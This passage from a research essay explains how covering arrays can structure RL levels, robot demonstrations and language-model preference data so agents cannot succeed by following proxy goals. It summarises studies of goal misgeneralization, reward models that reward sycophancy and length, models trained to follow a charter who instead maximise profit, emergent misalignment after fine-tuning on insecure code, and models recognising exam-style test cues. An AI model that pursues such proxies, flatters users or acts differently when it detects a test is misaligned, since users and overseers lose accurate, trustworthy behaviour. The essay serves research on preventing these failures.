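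Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often combinations appear, not just whether they do, and tested how uneven frequencies affect several classical learning algorithms. Uneven frequencies sometimes raised performance and sometimes lowered it. Standard measures of feature importance didn't predict the effect, and adding more data didn't always remove it. This was a pilot study on one dataset, so it doesn't provide a target frequency.

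*Explainable Validation and Feature Reduction in Machine Learning* (Badorf, Durso and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that compares how often combinations occur in different classes. The method reduced the number of features about as well as principal component analysis, and its results were easier to explain. The same comparison could help a designer find a background that almost always appears with one label, which two-way coverage would miss.

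### Factors that a program learns

Photographs don't come with a list of factors, so some researchers use a program to find them. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) uses a variational autoencoder, which describes each image by a few numbers that are meant to vary independently. It treats each number as a factor and divides the number's range into sections, which serve as the factor's values. With ten numbers and five sections each, there are 9,765,625 configurations but only 1,125 pairs of values.

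*TEASMA* (2023) describes a similar method by Dola and colleagues, Input Distribution Coverage, which measures t-way coverage of the learned factors. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method's scores correlate strongly with fault detection. But the method works only for inputs that resemble the autoencoder's training data. If the coin is always at the right-hand end in that data, nothing in training pushes the autoencoder to represent the coin and the end of the level with separate numbers, so the count may not include the missing combination.

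In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, Cody and Freeman (2023) used class labels to learn factors that move examples of different classes further apart. For six datasets, they divided the test examples into those a model got right and those it got wrong, and calculated the share of training combinations missing from each group. They took a larger difference between the groups to mean that coverage anticipated errors better. At least one set of learned factors beat the original factors in 10 of 18 comparisons, but on a dataset of rice grains the learned factors did worse at every strength.

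Group size could account for much of the difference. If a model is 90% accurate, the wrong answers make up a tenth of the test set, and a smaller group lacks more combinations whatever it contains. Cody and Freeman found that the difference grew with accuracy, as this explanation predicts. It was near zero only for a model with 48% accuracy, whose two groups were about the same size. Repeating the calculation with groups of equal size would show how much of the difference remains.

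### Coverage of neurons

Other researchers measure coverage inside the network. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. Neuron coverage is modelled on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a test suite runs. Later versions divide each neuron's range of activation values into sections or count combinations of neurons.

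*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) argues that the analogy with code fails. When a criterion divides the space of neuron outputs finely, adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool the network) appear throughout that space, while natural inputs are sparse. A search for higher coverage may therefore find errors only because it produces adversarial inputs. The paper's first experiments with natural inputs found no correlation between a test set's coverage and its number of errors.

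Other work also casts doubt on coverage as a measure of test quality. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) cites studies that found a correlation with adversarial inputs but no significant one with natural inputs. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) reports that invalid inputs can raise coverage. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks*, test suites built for higher neuron coverage detected fewer defects. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes some correlations between coverage and model quality that don't hold across datasets and test-set sizes.

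Coverage-driven testing may still find faults that other methods miss. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) found in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* that retraining a network with gradient-based methods, a standard defence against adversarial inputs, didn't repair the defects that coverage-driven methods uncovered.

Cody and colleagues replied to Li and colleagues that input coverage differs from neuron coverage. They compared two datasets instead of measuring coverage against every possible combination, which avoids a space full of adversarial inputs. They said their results on rotated digits show that coverage can correlate with errors on natural inputs.

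The reply successfully defends measuring inputs, but it doesn't refute the criticism of neuron coverage. Cody and colleagues never measured the classifier's neurons, and they concede that Li and colleagues may be right about methods that do measure neurons. Their evidence comes from artificially rotated digits and depends on one learned factor. Both sides could be right, since an image can contain an unfamiliar pair of values without activating any unusual neurons.

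The criticism matters less to a designer of training environments, who counts combinations of factors that a generator can build. Counting them also avoids a problem that Kim and colleagues found in Neural Coverage, a recent criterion based on how widely neuron outputs vary. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so a larger test suite gets a lower score. Adding an example to a dataset can't lower its t-way coverage, which has a fixed maximum of 1.

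### Accuracy and the proxy

Better accuracy on shifted data is not evidence that a model has dropped a proxy. Cody and colleagues did not add a proxy to their digit images. When the images were rotated by 60 degrees or more, their network recognized 9% or 10% of the uncovered ones, about as many as guessing among ten digits would. These errors were not goal misgeneralization, because the network could no longer recognize the digits.

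A model can also become more accurate while still relying on a proxy. Lanus and colleagues mention a classifier that was meant to tell huskies from wolves but detected snow, because its training data lacked huskies in snow and wolves in towns. Suppose its makers add photographs with new lighting and camera angles, but the wolves are still always in snow and the huskies never are. Coverage would rise, and the classifier might improve on dim or tilted photographs, but it could still use snow to identify wolves. A test set with the same gap wouldn't reveal this.

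The leave-one-out method from the aircraft study could test for the proxy. Researchers would train one classifier on all four combinations of animal and background, and another on an equal number of photographs that include no huskies in snow or wolves in towns. They would then compare how often each classifier calls a husky in snow a wolf. They should also check that both classifiers recognize huskies in towns, because a classifier that is poor at recognizing huskies anywhere could make the same mistake without relying on snow.

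## How would a procedural generator for reinforcement learning use a covering array?

A procedural generator builds each level from a few settings and a random seed. A designer who uses a covering array takes the settings from its fixed list of configurations and leaves the remaining details to the seed. For example, in a maze like the one Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, a mouse should reach the cheese, but agents can learn to head for the top-left corner instead.

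### A maze in 80 configurations

The designer starts by listing the factors:

| Factor | Values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese region | top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right | 4 |
| Wall density | sparse, medium, dense | 3 |
| Wall colour | brown, black | 2 |
| Dish | none, or in one of the four regions | 5 |
| Mouse's starting region | top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right | 4 |
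| Floor colour | white, grey, black | 3 |

The six factors allow 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 1,440 configurations. The objective depends only on the cheese region, so the other five factors make up the context.

Wall density, the share of cells that contain a wall, is continuous, so the designer divides it into three ranges. *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats the lighting of robot scenes the same way, with "warm light" covering colour temperatures from 2,700 to 3,500 kelvin. Each level should draw its exact density at random from its range, because always using the midpoint would leave the rest of the range out of training. The generator should also place the cheese at random within its region. Then, even in the top-left region, the cheese will usually be some way from the corner, so a mouse that heads for the corner can miss it.

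Next, the designer rules out impossible combinations. Black walls would be invisible on a black floor, and removing that pair leaves 1,200 configurations.

The designer then chooses the array's strength. If the contexts form an array of strength 2 and each one appears with all four cheese regions, the design refutes every proxy with at most three relevant factors. The dish and the starting region have 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of values, so the design needs at least 20 contexts, or 80 configurations. Strength 3, which covers every three-way combination in the contexts, would take at least 60 contexts, or 240 configurations.

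In this case, twenty contexts are enough for every permitted pair of context values to appear at least once. The dish's values are numbered a = 0 to 4 and the starting regions b = 0 to 3, in the order listed above, and each pair (a, b) defines one context. The remainder of a + b after division by 3 sets the wall density, and the remainder of a + 2b after division by 3 sets the floor colour. The walls are black if a + b is odd, unless the floor is black, in which case they are brown.

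Here are five of the 80 rows, checked against four proxies: "go to the top-left corner", "go to the dish", "get the cheese, but go to the dish if the walls are black", and "get the cheese, but go to the top-left corner in dense mazes with black floors".

| Cheese | Dish | Mouse starts | Walls | Floor | Proxies that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| top left | top left | top left | medium, black | grey | none |
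| top right | top left | top left | medium, black | grey | corner; dish; dish if walls are black |
| top left | top right | bottom right | dense, brown | black | dish |
| bottom left | top right | bottom right | dense, brown | black | corner; dish; corner if dense with black floor |
| bottom right | bottom right | top right | dense, black | white | corner |

Any rule that ignores the cheese picks the wrong region in 60 of the 80 rows. The conditional proxy about black walls fails in 18 rows, and the one about dense mazes with black floors fails in six, or 7.5%. If the designer suspects that last proxy, giving its two contexts about 1.4 times the weight of the others raises the share to 10%. The hardest three-factor proxy to expose fails for only one combination of cheese region, dish and starting region, which appears in one of the 80 rows. No design can guarantee a higher share for all such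 proxies.

### From configurations to levels

Each row has to produce many levels. Some seeds will wall off the cheese, and the program should then draw a new seed for the same row, not a new row. This happens more often in dense mazes than in sparse ones, so replacing the row would make dense mazes rarer in training. The program should also check how many of a row's levels distinguish the goals, since the route to the corner sometimes passes the cheese.

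Researchers have tested how an agent's performance on new levels depends on the number of levels it was trained on. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) trained CoinRun agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and others on an unlimited supply. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) repeated the test on all 16 Procgen games and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In the maze, 10,000 levels would be 125 per configuration.

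These numbers measure skill at new levels of the same kind. They don't show which goal an agent has learned, because the coin was at the right-hand end in the test levels too. Adding configurations therefore solves a different problem from adding levels. A thousand levels from one configuration can teach the mouse to get around walls without teaching it to look for the cheese, while a single level from each of the 80 configurations might leave it unable to get through an unfamiliar maze.

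The designer can also test the trained agent on the 1,120 permitted configurations that the 80 training rows leave out, using several new levels from each. If the agent competently goes to the wrong place in some of them, it may have learned a proxy that involves four or more factors. The designer can add the failing combinations to training, but will then need other unseen configurations for the final test, so it makes sense to set aside half of the 1,120 from the start.

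### When random levels are enough

A sceptic could object that the generator doesn't need a covering array. If it draws levels uniformly from the 1,200 permitted configurations, about 800 levels have a 99% chance of including every cheese region with every permitted pair of context values. By comparison, the CoinRun agents with an unlimited supply of levels played about two million different ones.

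The history of CoinRun supports the objection. *Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) lists 34 backgrounds, six kinds of ground, five characters and nine moving obstacles in CoinRun's generator. That makes 9,180 combinations, so two million levels would show each one more than 200 times on average. But the coin was always on the far right. A covering array of the factors that already varied would have changed nothing, while placing the coin at random would have supplied levels with the coin elsewhere without an array.

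When a generator draws every relevant factor independently and with almost no effort, the list of factors is more useful than the array. A designer who writes "coin position: right-hand end" in the list can see that this factor has only one value.

An array saves more work when some values are rare or some combinations are forbidden. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, a 2021 report on a Procgen competition, explains that the games generally place objects uniformly over valid locations, occasionally with further constraints. Such constraints can change how often each value appears without anyone noticing. In the maze, discarding every level with black walls on a black floor lowers the share of black floors from a third to a fifth. A list of configurations lets the designer set these shares directly.

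Constraints that involve the objective's own factor do more harm. If the generator never puts the cheese in the region where the mouse starts, perhaps to keep levels from being too easy, the crossed design shrinks to 60 rows. A rule that ignores the cheese still fails in at least 40 of them, but the rule "get the cheese, unless it is in the region where you started" succeeds in all 60. A minimum distance between mouse and cheese would prevent trivial levels without ruling out a whole set of configurations.

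Covering arrays also help a designer audit an existing generator. The designer samples a few thousand levels, records the factor values of each, and lists the combinations that never appear. If a combination is missing from 3,000 levels, the designer can be 95% confident that the generator produces it in less than 0.1% of levels. The designer can then build a configuration for each missing combination, much as Sarkar and Colbourn complete a random table by adding a row for each gap.

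### Evidence from robots

A covering array saves the most work when people have to build each configuration by hand. Researchers who train robots to imitate human demonstrations have to change tables and move cameras themselves, and several groups have tested which combinations are worth collecting demonstrations for.

In *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) counted the changes a person makes to the scene. In simulation with two factors of ten values each, showing each value at least once took 20 changes and worked almost as well as showing all 100 pairs. With five factors, success was lower, and only one of the strategies that required few changes clearly beat random choice. That strategy, Stair, changes one factor at a time and keeps the earlier changes.

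They also taught a real robot to put a fork into a container, with five factors of four values each. They gave ten demonstrations in each of 16 configurations. When they varied one factor at a time from a default scene, the robot succeeded in 59 of 90 tests with unseen pairs of values, compared with 22 when every demonstration used the default. Without a large set of earlier robot data, varying one factor at a time led to 28 successes instead of 59. When they used Stair, the robot succeeded in 31 of 40 trials in two new kitchens.

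Each strategy covers only 70 of the 160 pairs of values, although an orthogonal array could cover all 160 in the same 16 configurations. But any two rows of that array differ in four of the five factors, so working through it would take 60 changes, while Stair takes 15. A person rearranging a kitchen may reasonably prefer Stair for that reason, but the reason doesn't apply to a program, which can change five settings as easily as one.

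Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closest to the experiment needed here in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*. They told a simulated robot which of four objects to pick up, which of four containers to put it in, and which of four buttons to press afterwards, which makes 64 possible tasks. One robot trained on an orthogonal array of 16 tasks and another on all 64, with the same total number of demonstrations. The robot trained on 16 tasks succeeded in 78.2% of trials on the 48 tasks it had never seen, while the robot trained on all 64 averaged 78.6%.

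The 16 tasks did not rule out one proxy. In those tasks, any two of the three instructions determine the third, so the robot could have worked out the button from the object and the container. That rule would have given the wrong button in all 48 new tasks, so the robot's success suggests that it seldom used the rule. This fits the tendency of networks to learn functions that depend on few factors.

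Strength 1 was not enough when Wang and colleagues also trained a robot on four tasks in which each object always went with the same container and button. The robot succeeded in only 0.4% of trials on new combinations. Brief further training on one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks raised this to 54.7%. The robot had apparently learned the movements but not which instructions should control them. That resembles goal misgeneralization, although the success rate doesn't measure how often the robot competently carried out the wrong task.

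The experiment is stronger evidence for variety than for arrays. Wang and colleagues also tested random sets of about 16 tasks, required only to include every value at least once. These sets leave out roughly 30% of the pairs of values, but they also did about as well as the full 64 tasks. The array did beat random sets when a badly trained robot got only 16 or 32 more demonstrations. A test with human demonstrations showed little, because the robot succeeded in only 12% of trials on tasks it had trained on and 13% on new ones.

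In a harder task, the robot had to put two objects into different containers, but the instructions named only the second container, so where the first object could go depended on the instruction for the second. Wang and colleagues kept the number of training tasks fixed but reduced the number of different pairs of first object and second container. With fewer pairs, the robot did worse on new tasks and more often put the first object into the container meant for the second. A designer who can't cover everything should give priority to the factors that determine the right action, as a crossed design does.

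More variety can make a proxy stronger. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) raised the number of camera viewpoints in a simulation from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. Success on new combinations of viewpoint and task dropped to zero, because the viewpoint now identified the task.

They also filmed a real robot with two cameras, each paired with one object and its instruction. The robot learned to choose the object according to which camera was filming, and succeeded in only 20% of trials when they swapped the pairs. Then they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras. Success rose to 75% and the reliance on viewpoint disappeared, although the training data still contained only four of the six camera-object pairs. Full pairwise coverage guarantees that at least one configuration will contradict the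 proxy, but a network may stop using the proxy with only partial coverage.

A designer who can add only a few configurations needs to know which factors are the most likely proxies. In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained six robot models on data in which two parts of the instruction, such as the object's colour and type, always coincided, and then put the two in conflict. The models usually followed the colour, while the verb and the object's size influenced them least. Collecting more varied examples of the neglected factors beat other strategies in most tests, and in the test with all five factors it did so with half as many demonstrations. When the two factors were verb and size, however, one model did better with random choice (68%) than with this strategy (51%).

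That ranking may not apply to other kinds of model, so running a pilot is safer. In *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025) remove the demonstrations that vary one factor, then add them back in stages, retraining the robot each time. They fit a curve to the success rates and extrapolate it to predict how much more data on that factor would help. In five simulated tasks, each with 100 extra demonstrations to allocate among the factors, this method averaged 66.9% success, compared with 55.4% for an equal split. A maze designer could do the same with levels, measuring how often the mouse goes to the wrong place as well as how often it succeeds.

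### Environments for language-model agents

Language models now also train as agents in generated environments, where they use software tools to complete tasks. Collections of these environments are growing quickly, and *EnvSched* (2026) lists EnvFactory with 85, EnvScaler with 191 and Agent World Model with 1,000. Building these environments takes more than a random seed. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Scale-SWE, a system for programming tasks in which one agent builds the environment, a second writes the tests, and a third writes the problem description.

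*Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) reports that developers usually control variety by removing similar tasks or by covering categories and combinations of tools. It argues that these methods mostly measure surface differences, such as a task's wording, and may miss whether a model learns different abilities. The same objection applies to covering arrays, because an array could include every pairing of topic and writing style while the same proxy remains correct in every task.

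In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) trained 849 models on environments in which they separately controlled the variety of tools, tasks and databases. As the amount of data grew, adding new tools and databases became more effective than adding tasks. Wang and colleagues saw a compatible pattern in robots. With few demonstrations, concentrating on 16 tasks worked better than spreading the demonstrations over all 64, but the advantage shrank as the number of demonstrations grew. A designer with a small budget should therefore start with a small array and add configurations later. Both results concern success at the task and don't show whether the agents had learned a proxy.

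If the right tool is always first in the list that the agent sees, the agent can learn "use the first tool", however many databases and tasks the environments contain. The designer could instead let the right tool appear first, in the middle or last, and cross these three positions with a pairwise array of ten other three-valued factors, such as database size and request length. Fifteen contexts are enough for that array, so the design has 45 configurations, about half as many as EnvFactory has environments. Someone still has to check that the reward is correct in each configuration, and that work is a better reason to keep the number small than the effort of generating them.

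## How could fine-tuning data for language models be built this way?

A game's level generator can move a coin without changing the rest of the level. Fine-tuning data is only text, so the designer has to vary factors such as answer length or the user's opinion through the wording.

Preference data are a good place to start. Each example has a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. Developers use these examples to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly. If the better response is usually longer or usually agrees with the user, the reward model may learn to reward length or agreement. Excessive agreement, known as sycophancy, is common. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports it in all five reward models studied, on questions that each model got right when the user made no suggestion.

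### A preference dataset in twelve rows

Suppose a designer wants the reward model to prefer correct responses. Every prompt asks a question with two possible answers, and the user leans towards one of them. Responses A and B give opposite answers, so one is correct and one agrees with the user. The objective's only factor is which response is correct. Eight other factors have two values each, and six contexts are enough to show every pair of their values:

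| Context | Longer | Agrees with user | Has bold type | More confident | Topic | Language | User | Exam wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | science | English | beginner | no |
| 2 | B | B | A | B | history | English | beginner | yes |
| 3 | B | A | B | B | science | Spanish | professional | no |
| 4 | B | A | A | A | history | Spanish | professional | yes |
| 5 | A | B | B | B | science | Spanish | beginner | yes |
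| 6 | A | B | B | A | history | English | professional | no |

Exam wording, such as "Question 4 (2 marks)", is a cue that somebody is testing the model. The designer uses each context twice, once with A correct and once with B correct, which gives 12 rows out of 512 possible configurations. The proof for crossed designs shows that every proxy with at most three relevant factors ranks the wrong response higher in at least one row.

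Here are two contrasting examples from context 1:

| Prompt | Response A | Response B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm just learning to cook. I think water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain than at sea level. Am I right? | Yes, definitely. On a mountain, water boils at a **lower** temperature than it does at sea level. | No, it's probably higher. | A |
| I'm just learning to cook. I think water boils at a higher temperature on a mountain than at sea level. Am I right? | Yes, definitely. On a mountain, water boils at a **higher** temperature than it does at sea level. | No, it's probably lower. | B |

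The two examples differ only in the words "lower" and "higher". "Prefer the longer response", "prefer the response that agrees", "prefer bold type" and "prefer confidence" all select A both times, so they fail on the second example. "Prefer the shorter response" and "contradict the user" fail on the first. But the rule "prefer the response that contains 'lower'" gets both right, so each row needs many questions, including some where "higher" is the correct answer.

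The rows also expose many conditional proxies. A reward model that prefers correct responses but always agrees with professionals fails in three rows. If it defers only to professionals who write in Spanish, it fails in two. But no context has a professional asking an exam-style question in English, so a reward model that deferred to the user only in that case would get all 12 rows right. A 24-row design would expose it, since 12 contexts are enough to cover every three-way combination of values for up to ten two-valued factors.

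Real users often state no opinion, and two responses may be about equally long. If each of the eight factors had a third value for such cases, the designer could take Yang and colleagues' 15-row array for ten factors, delete two columns, and get a design with 30 rows.

The designer may not need a covering array if a program can write all 512 configurations, because 12,000 preference pairs spread evenly would include each configuration about 23 times.

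### Changing the answer and little else

Editing a text just enough to change its correct answer is an established technique. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked people to revise documents so that a different label became correct, without making unnecessary edits. For example, a reviser might turn a favourable review of a horror film into an unfavourable one. Classifiers trained only on the original documents failed on the revised ones, and vice versa. Classifiers trained on both sets did nearly as well on each as classifiers trained on that set alone, and they depended less on irrelevant cues such as genre.

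*Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) automated the edits by replacing the words that determine the label with their antonyms. An ordinary classifier's accuracy dropped by 10% to 37% on counterfactuals written by people. Adding the automatically generated ones to its training data raised accuracy by 12% to 25%.

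These edits cross the objective only with the contexts in the original documents, so any combination of contexts missing from the originals stays missing. A covering array would let the designer choose the contexts first and then write both versions of each.

### Reward models trained on edited pairs

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. The models' rankings differed from those of most human judges on 39.4% of pairs. This may be partly because annotators of the models' training data had favored lists, choosing the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one had it.

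To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had the feature and rewrote the rejected response to include it. Fine-tuning on these pairs reduced the average disagreement to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The researchers attribute the increases to overcorrection.

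The added pairs make overcorrection likely because the feature, such as a list, appears only in the rejected responses. The rule "avoid lists" therefore fits those pairs just as well as "ignore lists". A crossed design would put the list in the better response as often as in the worse one. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't test this.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) come closer to a crossed design in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. They had a language model raise or lower one real quality of a response, such as its factual accuracy, and trained the reward model to prefer the better version. They also attached pairs of responses to unrelated questions and labelled them as ties, since neither response answers the question. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, their method raised the accuracy of a model built on Gemma-2-9B from 81.2% to 87.8%, while an earlier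 augmentation method reached 82.5%. With a model built on Qwen2.5-7B, however, their method did worse than the earlier one on difficult chat examples.

This method needs no list of irrelevant factors, for the same reason that two crossed rows rule out every proxy that ignores the objective. But the edits are imperfect, because an edit that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer. The tied pairs help correct for this, and every version that included some kind of tied pair did better than the version without them.

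Ties would also fix a weakness in the 12-row design. A reward model could score correct responses above incorrect ones and use length only to score longer correct responses above shorter correct ones. It would get all 12 rows right, but a language model trained on its scores would still learn to write longer answers. The designer can prevent this by adding pairs of equally good responses that differ in length, tone or format and labelling them as ties.

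Removing one bias at a time can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted points for length. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed when they trained without the penalty. One likely reason is that expressing doubt takes extra words. The 12-row design varies both length and confidence. In contexts 4 and 5, the shorter response is the more confident one, and it is wrong once in each context.

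A reward model that passes every row can still fail later, because a language model trained on its scores will write responses unlike those in the dataset. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed test set can't show whether a bias has been removed or replaced by another. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough evidence to determine which had happened. They recommend using the reward model to select responses or train a language model, then measuring the responses' length, confidence and sycophancy as well as their correctness. They also advise repeating the test with at least two different starting models.

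### What ambiguous examples teach

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest language-model counterpart to CoinRun. Its models assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. Their goal could be to follow a charter that ranks crews by skill, recent work and other criteria, or to maximize profit by hiring the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on 8,192 examples in which both goals lead to the same choice of crew, then tested them on cases where the goals conflict. In other runs, they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favour a single goal.

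These are the percentages of conflicting cases in which models followed the charter, for models with no earlier training on documents about either goal:

| Model | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour the charter | 2% favour profit | All favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 11% | 12% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22% | 65% | 8% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 85% | 10% | 96% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 37% | 77% | 5% | 98% |

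Making 2% of the examples distinguishing ones changed the larger models' choices substantially but had almost no effect on the smallest model, although it could learn the charter from a full set of distinguishing examples. A pilot on a small model could therefore overestimate the share that a larger one needs. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the smallest model's two 2% figures aren't strictly comparable with the others because they come from an earlier selection of conflicting cases.

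Baines and colleagues also trained some models on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. After ambiguous fine-tuning, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter in 90% of conflicting cases. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%. Yet the two versions explained and endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation. A designer should therefore test a model's choices as well as asking about its goals.

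Another result supports including every setting of the objective's own factors. The charter has seven criteria for choosing a crew, but two of them never decided the answer in fine-tuning, so no example distinguished the full charter from a version without them. Even when every example favoured the charter, GLM-4.5-Air followed those two criteria in only 19% of the cases that depended on them, or 53% if it had read the charter documents.

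A narrow dataset can also leave an important factor with a single value. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a dataset of insecure code whose creators had instructed a language model to write as if it were hiding the flaws maliciously. Models fine-tuned on the code gave harmful answers to unrelated questions (emergent misalignment), but models fine-tuned on the same code with an educational purpose did not. The designer should therefore vary the writer's purpose.

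Gilligan-Lee and colleagues instead change the training method. They fine-tune once, find the main direction in which the model's weights moved, and train again without allowing movement in that direction. This removed all the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code and kept 98% of the skill it had gained. In the model trained on bad medical advice, misalignment fell only about fivefold.

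*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the amount of misalignment depends on the fraction of incorrect examples, and that further training on 200 harmless examples eliminated misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds a steady relationship between how strongly a model learns a behaviour in one domain and how far that behaviour spreads to another. This relationship holds across model families and sizes, so a small model might show where a behaviour will spread, even if it needs more examples to learn the behaviour.

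### What is harder than in a game

A rewrite that changes one factor often changes others. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, lengthening a sentence about the benefits of exercise also introduces technical terms such as "muscular fortification" and a new claim about exercising for 30 minutes a day. A model trained on the longer version could learn about jargon instead of length. To reduce such side effects, they rewrote each altered response again to remove the feature, then compared the two rewrites, so that both contained the kinds of changes the rewriting model tends to make.

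Designers can check many factors automatically. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and measures how many words a response shares with the prompt. Designers can train a simple classifier to pick the better response from these measurements alone. If the crossing worked, the classifier should do no better than chance on new questions.

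For some tasks, the data can be built without rewriting. Baines and colleagues had a language model write 100 templates, including memos, tables and letters, and a program filled in the crews and prices, so changing a price changed nothing else in the text. They kept ten templates for testing, which showed whether the models had learned more than the wording of the other 90.

Wrong labels do the most damage in unusual combinations. Annotators who like agreement will make most of their mistakes on rows where the agreeing response is wrong, which are the rows that should teach the model not to be sycophantic. Written instructions may not prevent this. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model labelled preferences using principles that discourage sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to its labels still rewarded sycophancy.

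The designer can avoid many labelling errors by choosing questions with known answers and taking the labels from an answer key. Otherwise, somebody should check a sample from every row, because one row can have many errors even when the overall error rate is low. If 100 randomly chosen pairs from a row contain no errors, the designer can be 95% confident that the row's error rate is below about 3%. Doing this for all 12 rows means checking 1,200 pairs.

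Some combinations read unnaturally. For example, a professional physicist is unlikely to ask whether water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. Giving professionals harder questions would make difficulty coincide with expertise, so difficulty could become a proxy too. It is better to choose questions that both kinds of user might ask, or to make difficulty another factor. The designer can ask readers to flag odd examples and then test the trained model on real prompts with the same factor values. A model that does well only on the artificial prompts may have learned to recognize them.

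Finally, a language model has already learned many correlations before fine-tuning. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 responses by eight models to accounts of personal conflicts in which readers had judged the writer at fault. Responses that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. A designer who collects responses from existing models instead of writing them to fit the rows will therefore import a correlation between sycophancy and length.

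An invented setting doesn't remove such associations completely. With only ambiguous examples, the Gemma models in the crew experiment followed the charter between 9% and 43% of the time, depending on the model. The designer should test the model on every row before fine-tuning to see which proxies it already favours. They should then fine-tune it on datasets of several sizes and test each version on new questions from the same rows to see how much data it takes to overcome those preferences.

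### Covering arrays in language-model testing

Researchers already use covering arrays to test language models. In *Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing*, Garn, Kampel and colleagues (2023) treat each replaceable word in a sentence as a factor and its synonyms as the values. A pairwise array then gives a small set of sentences that should all mean the same thing, so a change in the model's answer suggests a fault. The public dataset *KomMKonLLM* contains questions, synonyms, a covering array and the answers of six models, including Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-r1.

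The order of the answer options in a multiple-choice question can matter too. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* rearranges the options in a standard knowledge test using sequence covering arrays, which are sets of orderings that together put any few items in every possible order. It reports many inconsistent results for GPT-3.5 Turbo from relatively few tests. A designer could use the same arrays in training so that the position of the correct option doesn't become a proxy.

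Language models can also help write the list of factors. *Combinatorial Test Design Model Creation Using Large Language Models* reports that the models easily supply the necessary factors and values in common testing scenarios.

Two recent methods for building training data measure coverage of a model's internal features or representations, not of combinations of factor values. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a program that writes safety examples to activate chosen features inside a model. These examples covered 99.74% of the target features, more than random safety examples did with the same budget. *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* (2026) describes a method that selects examples to fill gaps in the model's internal representation of the existing data. The method also estimates how each example would affect training, because a useful prompt may come with a wrong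 response.

Garn and colleagues suggest that their sentences could serve as training data as well as tests. But nobody seems to have published an experiment that fine-tunes a language model on a covering array to stop it from learning a proxy.

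## What if the proxy is not on the list of factors?

A covering array guarantees nothing about a factor that the designer left off the list. The toy game's list has three factors, but its levels may also have music, a time limit and a program that decides whether the agent reached the coin. Whether an omission matters depends on how the unlisted factor behaves during training:

| Unlisted factor | Example | Agent that could still earn full reward | Remedy |
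|---|---|---|---|
| Varies independently in each level | music chosen at random | none, given enough levels | usually none needed |
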